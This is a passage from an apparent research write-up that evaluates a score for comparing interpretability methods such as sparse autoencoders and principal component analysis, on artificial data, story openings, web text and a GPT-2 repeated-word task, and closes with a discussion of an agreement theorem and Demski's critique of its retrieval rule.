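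Neither method determines which words a feature is about, and the score depends on this assignment. The experiment assigned each feature to the words with which it had mutual information. Assigning features by which predictions get worse when the feature is removed would give the wrong answer in the example with animals and tools. A model that reads from left to right can't use the topic to predict the first word, so the topic would be assigned only to words 2 and 3, as in the fourth row of the earlier table.

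On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder's features achieved 86% of the saving that the true concepts would give. A feature counted as "on" above a threshold, and the score was best when features were on 15% of the time, the true frequency of the planted concepts. On 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories, the sparse autoencoder again did best, but by a smaller margin. Its top feature detected "once upon a time there was a". On random stretches of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately.

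In another test, a list of five random words ended with a repeat of the first, and the language model GPT-2 had to supply the second. The shared concept was the identity of the repeated word, one of 50, which carries 5.6 bits. Principal component analysis scored better than the sparse autoencoder here. With four features, the sparse autoencoder used each to detect a single word, which conveys less than 0.6 bits in total. The principal components split the 50 words into broad sets, with each feature on about a fifth of the time, so four of them can convey up to 2.9 bits. The result is reasonable and shows that the score doesn't simply favour one method.

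These results support the score as a way to compare methods, at least on short texts. The number of sets of words doubles with each additional word, so checking every question soon becomes impossible. The experiment didn't test the theorem. That would require two separately trained autoencoders with good scores, and a check that the features of each, taken with everything above them, determine those of the other.

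Even if they did, the translation might be too hard to compute, as with natural latents, because the scores ignore how much computation reasoning takes. Demski finds the retrieval rule artificial because it requires fetching every notebook with a relevant tag, and would prefer a theory in which the top notebook contains directions on where to look next. But if that theory penalized only retrieval, the best policy would be to store a complete answer to every possible combination of questions. Demski suggests penalizing storage as well, so that shared concepts would be useful for saving space, but has not worked out whether an agreement theorem would still hold.
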